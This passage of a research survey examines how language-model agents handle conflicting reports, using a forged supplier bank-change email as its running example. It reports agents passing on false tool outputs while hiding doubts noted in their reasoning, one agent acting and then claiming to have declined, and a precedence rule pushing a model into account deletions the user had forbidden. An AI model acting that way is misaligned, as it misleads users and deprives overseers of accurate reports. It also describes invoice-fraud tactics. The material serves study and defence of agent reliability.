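Last-write-wins also scored 100 on the two realistic kinds in which the fact had changed. It scored 42 and 25 on the other two, where unreliable statements misled it. The data are synthetic, and Singh wrote most of the scenarios so that confident statements were true and hedged ones false. The perfect score therefore shows that the method works when wording tracks truth, but not how often wording tracks truth in real mail. The zero is closer to case F, since a thief has good reason to sound certain.

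Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, combine evidence differently in their system, BeliefMem. It also keeps several candidate values, but their probabilities need not add up to 1. When a new report supports a value with probability *p*, BeliefMem raises it to

min(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − Δ), 0.99),

where Δ is the strength that a language model assigns to the new evidence. This formula, called noisy-OR, gives the chance that at least one of two independent supports is sound. It has no neutral point, so even a very weak report raises the probability of its claim.

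BeliefMem has a separate rule for contradictions, which cuts the probability of the contradicted value to 0.25. New values start between 0.7 and 0.9. In the invoice case, the register would enter 4471 at 0.9 and the invoice would raise it to 0.99. One confident message would then enter 9026 at 0.9 and cut 4471 to 0.25, however much evidence had supported 4471. If the agent queried the register again and BeliefMem treated the result as new evidence of strength 0.95, 4471 would rise to 0.96 and 9026 would fall to 0.25. BeliefMem therefore favors the latest report, much as last-write-wins does, although the agent still sees the losing candidate.

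BeliefMem nevertheless did well on LoCoMo. With GPT-4o-mini, its word-overlap score was 42.4, compared with 22.6 when it kept only the most likely value of each fact and 28.5 when it kept all the values but hid the probabilities. This seems to conflict with Singh's finding on the same benchmark. Singh's last-write-wins version still listed every value it had seen, but that difference doesn't explain why hiding the probabilities lowered BeliefMem's score so much. Liao and colleagues describe the stored numbers as confidence scores, not calibrated probabilities, so an agent shouldn't use them as odds when deciding whether to pay.

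### Where the reliabilities come from

A company can estimate the reliability of a type of report from past cases by comparing how often it appears when its claim is true and when it is false. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 suppliers changed banks and announced it, and colleagues wrongly announced a change for 2 of the other 980. An announcement was therefore 490 times as likely for a supplier that had changed banks as for one that had not. The odds of a change were 20 to 980 beforehand, and an announcement raised them to 10 to 1.

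The figure of 20 correct announcements out of 22 already allows for how rarely suppliers move, so the agent should not use it as *r* and set it against a register rated 0.95. Doing so would lead the agent to favour the old account by 1.9 to 1. The count also leaves out forged notices from thieves. If thieves sent notices about 20 other suppliers a year, the odds that an announcement is correct would fall to 20 to 22. Since the agent can't tell case T from case F, the right odds depend on how common each case is.

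An agent can also learn from experience how reliable its advisers are. *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) starts every adviser at an estimated reliability of one half and adjusts the estimate as verified answers come in, with separate estimates for different kinds of question. On difficult tasks where almost all the advice was misleading, a Qwen model answered 68.6% of questions correctly with this memory, 50.6% when it read the advice without the memory, and 66.5% when it worked alone. Much of the protection came from ignoring the advisers altogether, which the model did on 79% of the questions. An agent that pays invoices would get its verified answers late, perhaps only when a supplier complained, and a thief could exploit a colleague's excellent record by writing in that colleague's name.

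If nobody verifies the answers, the agent can infer reliability from how the sources agree. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes methods that alternate between estimating the true values from the current source weights and recalculating the weights from those values. In its example, two of three sources give Barack Obama's birthplace as Kenya. The method selects the third source's answer, Hawaii, because that source has a higher weight based on its answers about other politicians. Most such methods need many facts per source, and they can fail badly when sources share errors.

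Zhang measured this failure with four programs that detect attacks in network traffic, by making some of them report the same wrong label. When one program was persistently wrong, a method that estimated reliability from agreement was 100% accurate, compared with 71% for a majority vote. Its accuracy fell to 45% when two were wrong, because it rated that pair as almost perfectly reliable, and to 0% when three were wrong.

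Wording is the easiest evidence of reliability to obtain and to fake. Singh therefore limits each statement's reliability to a maximum set by the channel it came through, so confident phrasing can't raise it further. When the maximum was below the neutral point, even a large number of false messages didn't change the agent's belief, though false text that arrived through a trusted tool still did. Like a fixed ranking, the limit also weakens true corrections. When Singh sent them through a channel with a maximum of 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%.

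## The view that an agent should check, disclose or ask before acting

The agent reads the same words in case T, where the supplier has moved, and case F, where a thief wrote the message, so it can't tell them apart by ranking or weighing the reports it already has. Defenders of checking conclude that the agent should look for new evidence. It can check a source whose answer would differ between T and F, or ask a person and hold the payment until they reply. It can also disclose the conflict by telling the user which reports disagreed and which one it followed. Two-level revision is the formal version of holding the payment, but only new evidence can end the hold.

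Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, measured how much an agent could gain by making better use of evidence already available. They gave small Qwen models a tool that predicted the subject of a scientific paper from a citation network. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, gave the tool's answer at least 97.6% of the time and was right in 48% of cases. Picking the best available answer for each paper would have raised that to 66%. Wang and Vemuri then tried to find a rule for when to distrust the tool, using clues such as its stated confidence. The best rules closed only a sixth to a third of the gap. Better clues might close more of it, but the agent would have to request them. The tool also offered a separate score that flagged doubtful predictions, and the agent could make six calls per question. In 83% of cases it made one call, for the prediction, and never requested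 the score.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the message about 9026 is forged. The payment is 10,000, and phoning the supplier costs 20 in staff time. Assume the call always reveals the truth. Assume also that if the agent pays 4471 and the supplier has closed that account, the bank returns the money, and charges and late fees come to 100.

| Action | Cost in case T (70%) | Cost in case F (30%) | Average cost |
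|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 9026 at once | 0 | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Pay 4471 at once | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Phone first, then pay | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The call saves 2,980 on average compared with paying 9026, but only 50 compared with paying 4471. To be worth making, it has to beat both. If *p* is the probability of forgery, *L* the payment, *d* the cost of paying a closed account and *c* the cost of the call, the agent should phone when

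*c* < min(*pL*, (1 − *p*)*d*).

For the payment of 10,000, this holds whenever *p* is between 0.2% and 80%, so the agent doesn't need a precise estimate of how common forgery is. Above 80%, it does better to pay 4471 and accept a small risk that the money comes back.

For a payment of 50, paying 9026 without a check risks an average loss of 15, so a call costing 20 isn't worthwhile. The break-even point for a single payment is about 67. But if the agent pays the supplier 50 every month and nobody would notice a theft for a year, 600 is at stake, the average loss is 180, and the agent should phone. A thief who learns that the company never checks payments below 67 can also send many small invoices, which would make forgery more common among small payments than large ones.

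A call can also give the wrong answer. If the call missed one forgery in 100, the average loss from those forgeries would be 30, bringing the total cost of phoning to 50. That is still less than the 70 for paying 4471 at once.

### A channel the sender does not control

If the agent calls a number printed in the message, the thief confirms 9026 in case F, and the supplier confirms it in case T. Because the answer is the same in both cases, the chance of forgery is still 30%. The agent has spent 20 and still stands to lose 3,000 on average. If it instead calls the supplier's real number, and the call fails to detect only one forgery in 100, a confirmation multiplies the odds that the message is genuine by 100, from 7:3 to about 233:1.

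The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* page advises looking up the company's phone number independently rather than using one that a possible scammer provides. *Business Email Compromise (BEC)*, from the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), recommends confirming account changes with the intended recipient through a second channel. It also warns that fraudsters frequently break into genuine business email accounts, so a reply to the supplier's real address could reach the thief too.

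The company must also protect the phone number. If any email can update a supplier's contact details, the thief can send a new phone number one week and a new account the next. Asking the user has a similar limitation, because a user who has only read the same email can't add evidence. Querying the same tools again doesn't help either, because the register will return 4471 in both cases and another mail search may find a second message from the thief.

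### Agents that pass on false returns

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested how 14 models respond when a tool returns plausible but false output. They took a normal output and changed only the part that affected the answer.

- **Web search.** The models answered 418 factual questions. The altered results gave a wrong answer that was once correct or easy to confuse with the right one, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one.
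- **Sub-agent.** A second model supplied summaries of papers and novels, with one main claim replaced. For example, a summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models, said that it used convolution instead of attention.
- **Code executor.** The models solved 300 arithmetic problems with a program that ran their code. It multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

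The adoption rate is how often the agent's final answer contained the false content when the agent had received it. The override rate is the same measure for only the questions the model could answer correctly without a tool.

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

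An agent can reasonably accept a false result, since people give agents search tools to find information the model lacks. The override rate is therefore more worrying. Without a tool, all 14 models correctly answered that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several changed their answer to Albert II after receiving altered search results. Agents adopted implausible answers less often, but when the altered results contained the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, they still adopted it 12.6% of the time.

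Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the search questions to four larger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. The models adopted the false answer 49% to 59% of the time, and 33% to 40% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching. The samples were small, and the uncertainty range for Sonnet's rate on the questions it had answered correctly runs from 14% to 55%.

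The models could often have caught the arithmetic errors. Six of them adopted the false result in 1.8% of cases when a user supplied it in the prompt, compared with 40.2% when it came from the code executor. The conditions differed in other ways, including whether the model had a tool to call, but the models could clearly do most of these sums themselves.

### Telling agents to check

Yang and colleagues then added one of three instructions to the prompts of the same six models. "Compare" told the model to weigh the return against its own knowledge and the constraints of the task. "Verify" told it to seek independent counterevidence when there was a conflict, instead of just repeating the query. "Disclose" told it to state the competing claims, the basis for each and which one it used. The table gives adoption rates for false returns, with accuracy on true search results in the last column.

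| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor | Accuracy with true search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% | 94.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% | 90.9% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% | 94.2% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% | 93.3% |

"Compare" worked best for search and the sub-agent, but it also made the models reject some true returns. "Verify" reduced adoption with almost no loss of accuracy, so the researchers recommend starting with it.

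The experiment probably understates how much checking can achieve, because follow-up calls gave an agent little independent evidence. The researchers altered the results of follow-up searches as well, and a second call to the sub-agent returned the same false summary. The code executor applied the same factor each time, so running the code again gave the same wrong number. An agent could have exposed this fault by printing a number it already knew, such as 1, because the executor would have returned a different number.

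The models were only slightly less likely to adopt false search results with low reliability labels than those with high ones. When the prompt told the models to consider the labels, they adopted 70.3% of the false results marked "low" and 74.9% of those marked "high". With numerical ratings, they adopted 71.5% of the results rated 0.10 and 73.7% of those rated 0.95.

A vague instruction to check may not help. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) introduced a single fault into multi-step tasks, in 1,920 trials with six models. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no fault, so the 58.8% includes some false alarms. The reasoning versions of the models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the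 ordinary versions. A line in the prompt asking the agent to check each result did not improve detection in the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 that received it. A forged email arrives without an error message, so it is the kind of fault that agents often miss.

Agents do much better when they can get reliable evidence later. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes 3,175 runs on questions that require several pieces of information. The researchers took successful runs, replaced one essential tool output with a faulty one, and let the agent continue with tools that hadn't been tampered with. The agent still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the runs they judged. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of cases and Llama-3.3-70B in 71% to 78%, depending on the conditions. The tasks and models differ from those of Yang and colleagues,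 so the figures aren't directly comparable, but access to reliable evidence later probably explains much of the difference.

### Conflicts the user never hears about

In the workshop study, 54.8% of the judged runs ended with the correct answer but did not explicitly acknowledge that earlier evidence was wrong. These runs made up more than three-fifths of the recoveries. The user gets the right answer but doesn't learn that a tool is faulty. In case F, an agent that quietly paid 4471 would protect this payment but leave the company unaware that a thief was writing to its staff.

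Failing to warn users does more harm when the answer is wrong. Yang and colleagues found warnings in 4.2% of the search and code answers that passed on false content. The figure was 1.5% without Muse Glimmer, a model that warned users in about half of such search runs.

The agents often expressed doubts in their reasoning but rarely passed them on to the user. Qwen3-30B-Think adopted a false result from the code executor in 355 runs. Its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 312 of these runs and included the correct value in 259, but none of the 355 answers warned the user. The larger Qwen3-235B-Think mentioned a conflict in 166 of 173 such runs and warned the user in 12. Some of the conflicts mentioned concerned rounding or formatting rather than the number itself.

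*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* examines disclosure when neither source is clearly wrong. In each of its 52 scenarios, a saved memory of the user's preferences or past practice conflicted with a written procedure from the developer. For example, the two might name different servers for deploying software. Across 1,383 runs with three open-weight models, the agent disclosed nothing in 89.0%, named the conflict in 5.1%, and stopped to ask in 5.9%. The keyword rule used to classify the replies may have missed some disclosures, but most of the silent runs contained no text. Of the 887 runs in which the agent acted by calling a tool, 876 had no accompanying text.

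That result suggests a remedy for cases where an agent replies only with a tool call. The developer can require a field in the call for conflicting evidence, or have the payment program refuse a new account number until the agent has filled in that field. The paper's argument for disclosure is that when an agent chooses silently, the user loses the chance to notice and correct the choice, whichever source the agent followed.

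A disclosure has to come early enough to be useful. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on *AgentAbstain*, a benchmark of paired tasks in which conflicting evidence was the hardest category. One task asks for a briefing on a policy document whose metadata gives the version as 2024, while a registry gives 2025. The agent should report the discrepancy instead of writing the briefing. In tasks where the agent could discover the problem only by using tools, 74% of the failures occurred after a tool had returned the information that should have stopped the agent.

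Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs in which the agent should have held back, it acted and then claimed to have declined. In another 17.8%, it held back without explaining why. If the task were to pay an invoice, the supplier would go unpaid and nobody would look into it. A warning after a fraudulent bank transfer can't prevent the theft, but it may help to recover the money. The FBI tells victims to contact their bank immediately so that it can contact the receiving bank.

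### Scoring deference by which source was right

An agent that ignored its tools would have an adoption rate of zero, but it would be useless for most of the work people give agents. A test therefore has to record whether the tool was right whenever the agent followed it. *MemToC* does this for conflicts between a tool and the model's memory, since its researchers supply the tool's output and know what the model answers without a tool.

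| | Tool is right | Tool is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Memory is right | Give the answer they share | Keep the answer from memory |
| Memory is wrong | Follow the tool | Reject both and report the conflict |

The four instruction-tuned models in *MemToC*, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, came close to always following the tool. When only the tool was right, they followed it in 86.0% to 93.1% of cases. When only their memory was right, they kept their own answer in 6.5% to 17.1% of cases. When both were wrong, they repeated the tool's answer at least 78% of the time. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model followed correct tools 96% of the time but kept only 21% of its correct answers when the tool was wrong. Two annotators read 120 responses to incorrect tools and found none that acknowledged the disagreement between the tool and the model's memory.

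Measuring both kinds of error also shows when an apparent improvement is only greater distrust of tools. Fine-tuning a Mistral model on examples of the right choice raised the share of its correct answers that it kept by 41.8 percentage points, but the model then followed correct tools 27.6 points less often. A test that used only false tool outputs would have shown only the improvement.

### The cost of asking

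Checking takes time, and an agent that asks about every discrepancy leaves the user much of the work it was supposed to do. People who receive dozens of questions a day may also start approving actions without reading the questions, which would make asking useless.

There is evidence for this objection. *MemToC* found that telling a small Llama model it could withhold its answer and report a disagreement cut the rate at which it followed correct tools from 88% to 24%. Among the stronger models that Liu and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.7 was more cautious than Gemini 3.1 Pro. It correctly held back more often (79.0% of cases against 65.4%) but correctly acted less often (76.5% against 90.5%), and both models got about 59% of the pairs right.

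A company that wants its agent to ask fewer questions may add a rule that one source always takes precedence. In *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, a rule favoring the written procedure reduced how often GPT-OSS-20B stopped to ask, from 31 of its 79 text replies to 11 of 53. More seriously, the rule made the model more likely to take actions, such as deleting accounts, that the procedure required but the user's saved memory prohibited. In scenarios with this conflict, the model took the action in 28% of runs without the rule and 90% with it, although the rule didn't mention safety or permissions.

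The reply to the objection is that the agent should check only when the answer could change what it does and the stakes justify the effort. If two reports disagree about whether an invoice is due on Friday or Monday, an agent that is going to pay it today has no reason to ask, but it does have a reason if they disagree about the account number for a large payment. Yang and colleagues tested a similarly conditional "verify" instruction, which applied only when a tool's output conflicted with something else the model had reason to believe. The instruction barely affected accuracy when the tools were right.

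Checking also costs less than a call for every payment would, because once the supplier has confirmed its account and the clerk has updated the register, the agent can pay every later invoice without calling again. Suppose the company with 1,000 suppliers receives 20 genuine notices a year, 2 mistaken ones and 20 forgeries. At 20 a call, phoning about all 42 costs 840. If the agent believed them all and each forgery diverted a single payment of 10,000, the company would lose 200,000. The agent can pay other suppliers while it waits. It can also give the user both account numbers, their sources and the phone number already on file, so that the user only has to make one call.

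Sometimes nobody can reach the supplier before the payment is due, and the agent has to act on the evidence it has. With the figures used here, it should pay 4471 and tell the user about the message. If that is wrong, the company loses 100 in charges and late fees, rather than the 10,000 it could lose to a thief.

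## Do present agents follow recency over provenance?

Experiments so far don't settle whether an agent that can't check conflicting facts with the original source would follow the newer report or the better-sourced one, because researchers have mostly tested recency and provenance separately. Models respond to dates, arrival order and the names of sources. They can favour either the earliest or the latest report, and can prefer a claim that appears twice to one from a better source. One experiment tested order and source together for conflicting instructions, and the result depended on the model family.

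### One cue at a time

Carletti and colleagues compared several cues on the same task. A model was given two sources that pointed to opposite answers and had to predict whether a risk value between 0 and 1 would be above or below 0.5 a minute later. The researchers tested seven open-weight models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on 2,000 cases in each of four settings.

| Setting | The two sources | Which one was right |
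|---|---|---|
| No cue | Numerical readings and a written summary of the same minutes | Sometimes the readings, sometimes the summary |
| Dates | Readings and a summary of different periods, with timestamps | The one covering the later period |
| Reliability | As in the first setting, but half the readings were missing or a note said the summary used partly corrupted data | The undamaged one |
| Forecast | Readings or a summary, and an external tool's prediction | The readings or summary |

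The models did best with dates, worse with the reliability cues and worst with the forecasts. Several Qwen3 and Gemma models were almost always wrong when the forecast came last, but rarely made mistakes when given only the observations. The Llama and Mistral models were misled by the forecasts less often. Larger Qwen3 models were not consistently better at choosing between the sources.

This ranking of cues comes from comparing separate settings. No prompt paired a newer but doubtful source with an older, sound one, so the results don't show which the models would have followed.

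The cues also differed in how much reason they gave for doubt. In one example prompt, four of eight readings are missing, but the other four (0.36, 0.19, 0.15 and 0.16) still suggest a low value, and the missing readings are no evidence that these are false. The correct answer is "high" only because the researchers made the undamaged source right in every case. A model that gets this wrong has missed the cue, but its answer isn't unreasonable.

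The forecasts' influence is hard to attribute to a single cue. A model might have followed a forecast because it had the latest timestamp, because it came from a tool, or because nothing else in the prompt gave a value for the minute in question. According to the prompt, the tool had analysed the same observations, so the forecast added no independent evidence. An agent could make the same mistake when one tool returns a finished answer and the others return only the records behind that answer.

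### First or last to arrive

Carletti and colleagues found that in all four settings, the source placed later in the prompt generally had more influence. Older models had no common tendency. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), Xie, Zhang and colleagues gave each model two passages, one supporting the answer it had given from memory and one contradicting it. The table shows how often the models kept their answer, excluding replies of "uncertain". PopQA questions are about particular people and things, and StrategyQA questions are true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning.

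| Model | PopQA, supporting passage first | PopQA, supporting passage last | StrategyQA, supporting passage first | StrategyQA, supporting passage last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 46.7% | 40.1% | 59.5% | 42.2% |
| GPT-4 | 60.9% | 62.7% | 73.6% | 70.5% |
| PaLM 2 | 38.6% | 72.2% | 43.6% | 76.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 33.3% | 82.8% | 84.0% | 86.2% |

ChatGPT favoured the first passage, PaLM 2 favoured the last, and the order barely affected GPT-4. Moving the supporting passage changed Llama 2's results by almost 50 percentage points on PopQA but about 2 on StrategyQA, so the effect of order can vary between datasets even for a single model.

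More recently, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, found that seven models gave more weight to earlier evidence. The seven included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers asked for summaries of conflicting evidence and estimated how much each piece had contributed. Let *v*(*S*) be the average log-probability per token that a small scoring model assigns to the summary when it sees only the set of pieces *S*. With *n* pieces in all, the contribution of piece *i* is its Shapley value,

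*φᵢ* = Σ [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)] / (*n* · C(*n* − 1, |*S*|)),

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and C(*n* − 1, |*S*|) is the number of such sets with the same size as *S*. The formula gives the average amount by which adding piece *i* makes the summary more predictable. The researchers then set negative values to zero and converted the rest to shares.

In summaries by Llama 3.1 8B, the first piece of evidence had a 69.0% share when the documents described different people or things with the same name, compared with roughly 34% under an equal split. Its share was 38.4% when the sources differed in level of detail and 35.0% when they expressed opposing views, compared with roughly 19% and 22% under an equal split. Randomizing the order of the evidence did not remove the first position's advantage.

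Every piece in these tasks was legitimate, so a summary dominated by one source is unbalanced but doesn't show that the model believed that source over the others. A further experiment links the imbalance to wrong answers. When the researchers shifted Llama's internal activations towards the average of those that each piece produced alone, accuracy rose from 19.5% to 38.7% on questions about facts that change over time, and from 27.5% to 35.4% on questions with planted misinformation. The model had evidently been making poor use of some of the evidence, though these gains don't establish that its errors came from following the first piece.

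Whether conflicting instructions share a message may explain part of the disagreement about order. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 14 open-weight models on conflicting instructions, such as two different styles for writing a field name. They scored about 1.89 million replies to the 1,080 scenarios in their benchmark, WhoWins. Among replies that obeyed either instruction, models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time when both were in one message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. With separate messages, Qwen 3 models usually followed the later one, while the two gpt-oss models followed the earlier one 53% of the time.

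Yang and colleagues put all the evidence in one prompt, so their result fits this pattern. But Carletti and colleagues also used a single prompt and found that later evidence had more influence, as Xie and colleagues did for PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Message boundaries therefore can't be the whole explanation. The tasks also differed. Some models chose between two answers immediately after reading the evidence, some summarized several sources, and some carried out instructions. None of these experiments varied the type of task while keeping the conflict and layout the same.

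An agent normally receives its task first and each tool return later, in a separate message, which may lead it to favour the latest return. Laddha and colleagues found that Qwen 3 models followed the later of two conflicting instructions 17 to 29 percentage points less often when both came before the task than when the task came first or between them. They suggest that a model may read a line after the task as a correction to it. However, a mail search can put several emails into one return, and the model might then favour the first. If the search lists the newest email first, the model will appear to favour recent information.

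WhoWins tests conflicting instructions, not conflicting facts. A later instruction can legitimately replace an earlier one, so following the later message is not always a mistake in these tests. A model that follows the later of two instructions may not accept the later of two conflicting facts, such as account numbers. At most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or expressed doubt, according to the researchers' keyword patterns.

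A model may register a conflict without mentioning it. Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of two open models to separate conflicting evidence from consistent evidence. For most kinds of conflict, the classifiers scored the conflicting case higher in more than 85% of comparisons. But the researchers often made the consistent versions by removing the conflicting evidence, which shortened the prompt, so the classifiers may have responded to prompt length as well as conflict.

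### Changing only the date

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested the effect of claimed dates alone by adding invented publication dates to passages without changing the text. Seven models, none newer than GPT-4o or Qwen2.5, first ranked 100 search results by relevance to a query. The researchers then dated the lowest-ranked passage 1 January 2025 and each passage above it one year earlier than the last, so the top passage was dated 1926. They then asked the models to rank the list again.

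The average date of the top ten moved forward by 0.8 to 4.8 years, depending on the model and the collection of queries. One passage moved 95 places. In a separate test, four of the models chose between two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. The researchers dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, then asked again. On average, Qwen2.5 72B switched in 8.9% of cases and Llama 3 8B in 25.2%.

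These results are weaker evidence of a preference for new dates than they first appear. The top ten passages started with the ten oldest dates, so replacing any of them with other passages would have made the group's average date more recent. The next ten passages are more informative because their average date could have moved either way. It became more recent for every model in both collections, but by less than a year. The pairwise test had no reported run in which both passages had the same date. Some choices between equally relevant passages must have been close enough for any added text to change them.

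Even the largest shift made the top ten only 4.8 years newer, whereas ranking by date alone would have made it 90 years newer. The dates influenced the models' judgement of relevance but didn't replace it, and choosing the newer of two equally relevant passages is reasonable.

Dates had a much stronger effect in the study by Carletti and colleagues, but they were also more relevant to the question. In their example of a date conflict, the older readings end at 14:09, the newer summary ends at 14:33, and the question is about 14:34. A model could find the right source by choosing the one whose period is closest to 14:34, without applying a general rule that newer reports are more accurate.

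Yang and colleagues collected conflicts about changing facts, which separate these two strategies better. Many of the questions concern a particular year, which may fall before, between or after the dates in the evidence, so the newest statement is not always the right one. GPT-5 answered 68.0% of this category correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 61.9%. Models can notice dates and still fail to use them properly, which agrees with Ahmed and colleagues' finding that an explicit end date for a rule helped far more than a publication date.

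### An explicit correction

A report labeled as a correction gives the agent more than a date, because it identifies the earlier statement to replace. In *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make the replacement properly. In one task, the model has a list of possible rules about groups of three numbers. It learns whether particular groups obey the hidden rule and must list every rule that is still possible. In some cases, a later message marked CORRECTION changes an earlier result.

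Suppose the candidate rules are "the numbers are in ascending order" and "their sum is greater than 10", and the model is first told that 3, 8, 1 obeys the hidden rule. This eliminates the ascending-order rule, since 1 comes after 8, but not the sum rule, since the sum is 12. If a correction then says that 3, 8, 1 does not obey the hidden rule, the model has to restore the ascending-order rule and eliminate the sum rule. The other task has the same structure, with possible faults in an electrical circuit instead of rules.

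Qwen3.5-9B failed to produce the exact list after a correction in 60.0% of the rule cases and 62.7% of the circuit cases. The older Qwen2.5-7B failed in 98.0% of each. Failures were more common when more messages separated the original result from its correction. Qwen3.5-9B's failure rates were higher, at 69.0% and 63.5%, when the prompt spelled out the procedure, including restoring candidates that a correction made possible again. Reinforcement learning on the same kind of task reduced its failure rates to 8.0% and 15.9%.

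The models could fail 60% of the cases without disregarding 60% of the corrections, because a case counted as a failure if any of several repeated runs contained the error, and a partly updated list was also wrong. Much of the difficulty lay in keeping an accurate list at all, since Qwen3.5-9B also failed in 47.0% and 43.2% of cases that contained no correction, where it only had to keep its list unchanged as redundant evidence arrived.

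Remarks that gave no evidence also readily changed the models' answers. Adding such remarks turned a correct list into an incorrect one at least once in 83.7% of the rule cases and 95.4% of the circuit cases for Qwen3.5-9B. Appeals to authority were the most harmful. The same model could therefore fail to apply a genuine correction yet change its answer because of an irrelevant statement. However, Xu and colleagues made every correction true and did not compare the same message with and without the word "correction", so their results don't show how much that label affects a model's answer.

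### The name of the source

An agent can prefer the register to the mailbox only if the name of the source affects its choice. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested this with 13 open-weight models and 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. The two tables in each pair described the same invented person, place or organisation but differed in one detail, such as a nationality. The sources were invented too, so the models could not rely on what they had learned about a real newspaper or agency.

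The researchers first measured the probability that a model chose the answer in table A when neither table had a source. They then added source *x* to table A and source *y* to table B, and calculated

preference for *x* over *y* = *P*(A with sources) − *P*(A without sources).

Subtracting the original probability removes any preference the model had for the answer without a source. The researchers presented every pair in both orders to balance out the effect of position. Across the models, government sources ranked first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All 13 tended to prefer newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers.

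Repetition reversed this ranking. When the prompt showed a social media user's table twice and the government's table once, all the models favoured the social media user. The second copy changed their preference by an average of 30.0 percentage points, even though it came from the same user. When the copies had two different user names, the change was 33.9 points. When one table listed both user names as its sources, the change was only 6.2 points, and the models still favoured the government. The models responded much more to a second copy of the text than to a second source, but they should do the opposite, because a copy adds no evidence.

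Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, favored the government over a social media user by 3.4 points, while repetition moved the result by 33.2 points. An instruction to consider credibility and ignore repetition generally helped the models, but in most cases didn't restore their original ranking. Fine-tuning Gemma and adding an instruction about credibility reduced the effect of repetition to 7.2 points and raised the government's advantage to 9.1.

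In the invoice case, an agent that favoured repeated values would choose 4471, because both the register and the invoice reader return it. If the agent searched the mail again, 9026 would also appear twice. An agent that repeats a query because it is unsure could therefore become more confident without learning anything. Developers can remove exact copies before the model reads them, but should keep a record of which sources each claim came from.

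Asking a model which source it trusts does not reliably predict which one it will choose. Schuster and colleagues compared models' stated credibility judgements with the answers they had chosen. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was in the same direction as the preference shown in the model's answers, and stronger. In 38, the model significantly favoured one source when asked and the other when choosing an answer.

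The name of a source can also mislead. Laddha and colleagues cite an experiment by Kumar and Chopra (2026) in which a note from a "verified source" supported a wrong answer to a trivia question. In seven of eight models, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of correct answers. A model that responds to such words prefers some provenance claims over others, but it isn't necessarily tracking where the text came from.

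### Order and source together

WhoWins comes closest to testing recency against provenance, although the conflicts it tests are between instructions. Laddha and colleagues placed conflicting instructions from the user, a tool result and a saved memory note in every order. This let them measure how often the later instruction won and how often the user's instruction beat the tool's. In the table, 50% means the cue made no difference.

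| Model | Later instruction won | User's instruction beat the tool's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, thinking off | 89% | 53% |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking on | 81% | 59% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, thinking off | 67% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, thinking on | 67% | 65% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 58% | 77% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 51% | 69% |

Qwen3-14B mainly followed the order of the messages. The gpt-oss models mainly followed the source, and Qwen3.5-122B responded to both about equally. The pattern was similar for instructions from the operator, which should have the most authority. When a lower-ranking instruction came after the operator's, and counting only replies that followed one of the two, Qwen 3 models followed the operator 6% to 17% of the time, Qwen 3.5 models 12% to 42%, and the two gpt-oss models 63% and 76%. Including replies that followed neither instruction lowers the gpt-oss figures to 35% and 51%.

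OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to rank instructions by role, which probably explains some of the difference, although the families also differ in their message formats. The tendency to follow recency is evidently not fixed in language models, and training may be able to change it. However, a role with more authority over instructions is not necessarily more reliable about facts.

Stating the ranking also helped. In another WhoWins experiment, each instruction had a priority number, and models were told that the lower number wins. Among replies that followed one of the instructions, Qwen3.5-122B obeyed the rule 95% of the time with thinking on and 76% with thinking off. No model reached 95% when replies that followed neither instruction were also counted. A company that wants the register to prevail should say so in the prompt, but it shouldn't rely on the prompt alone to protect a payment.

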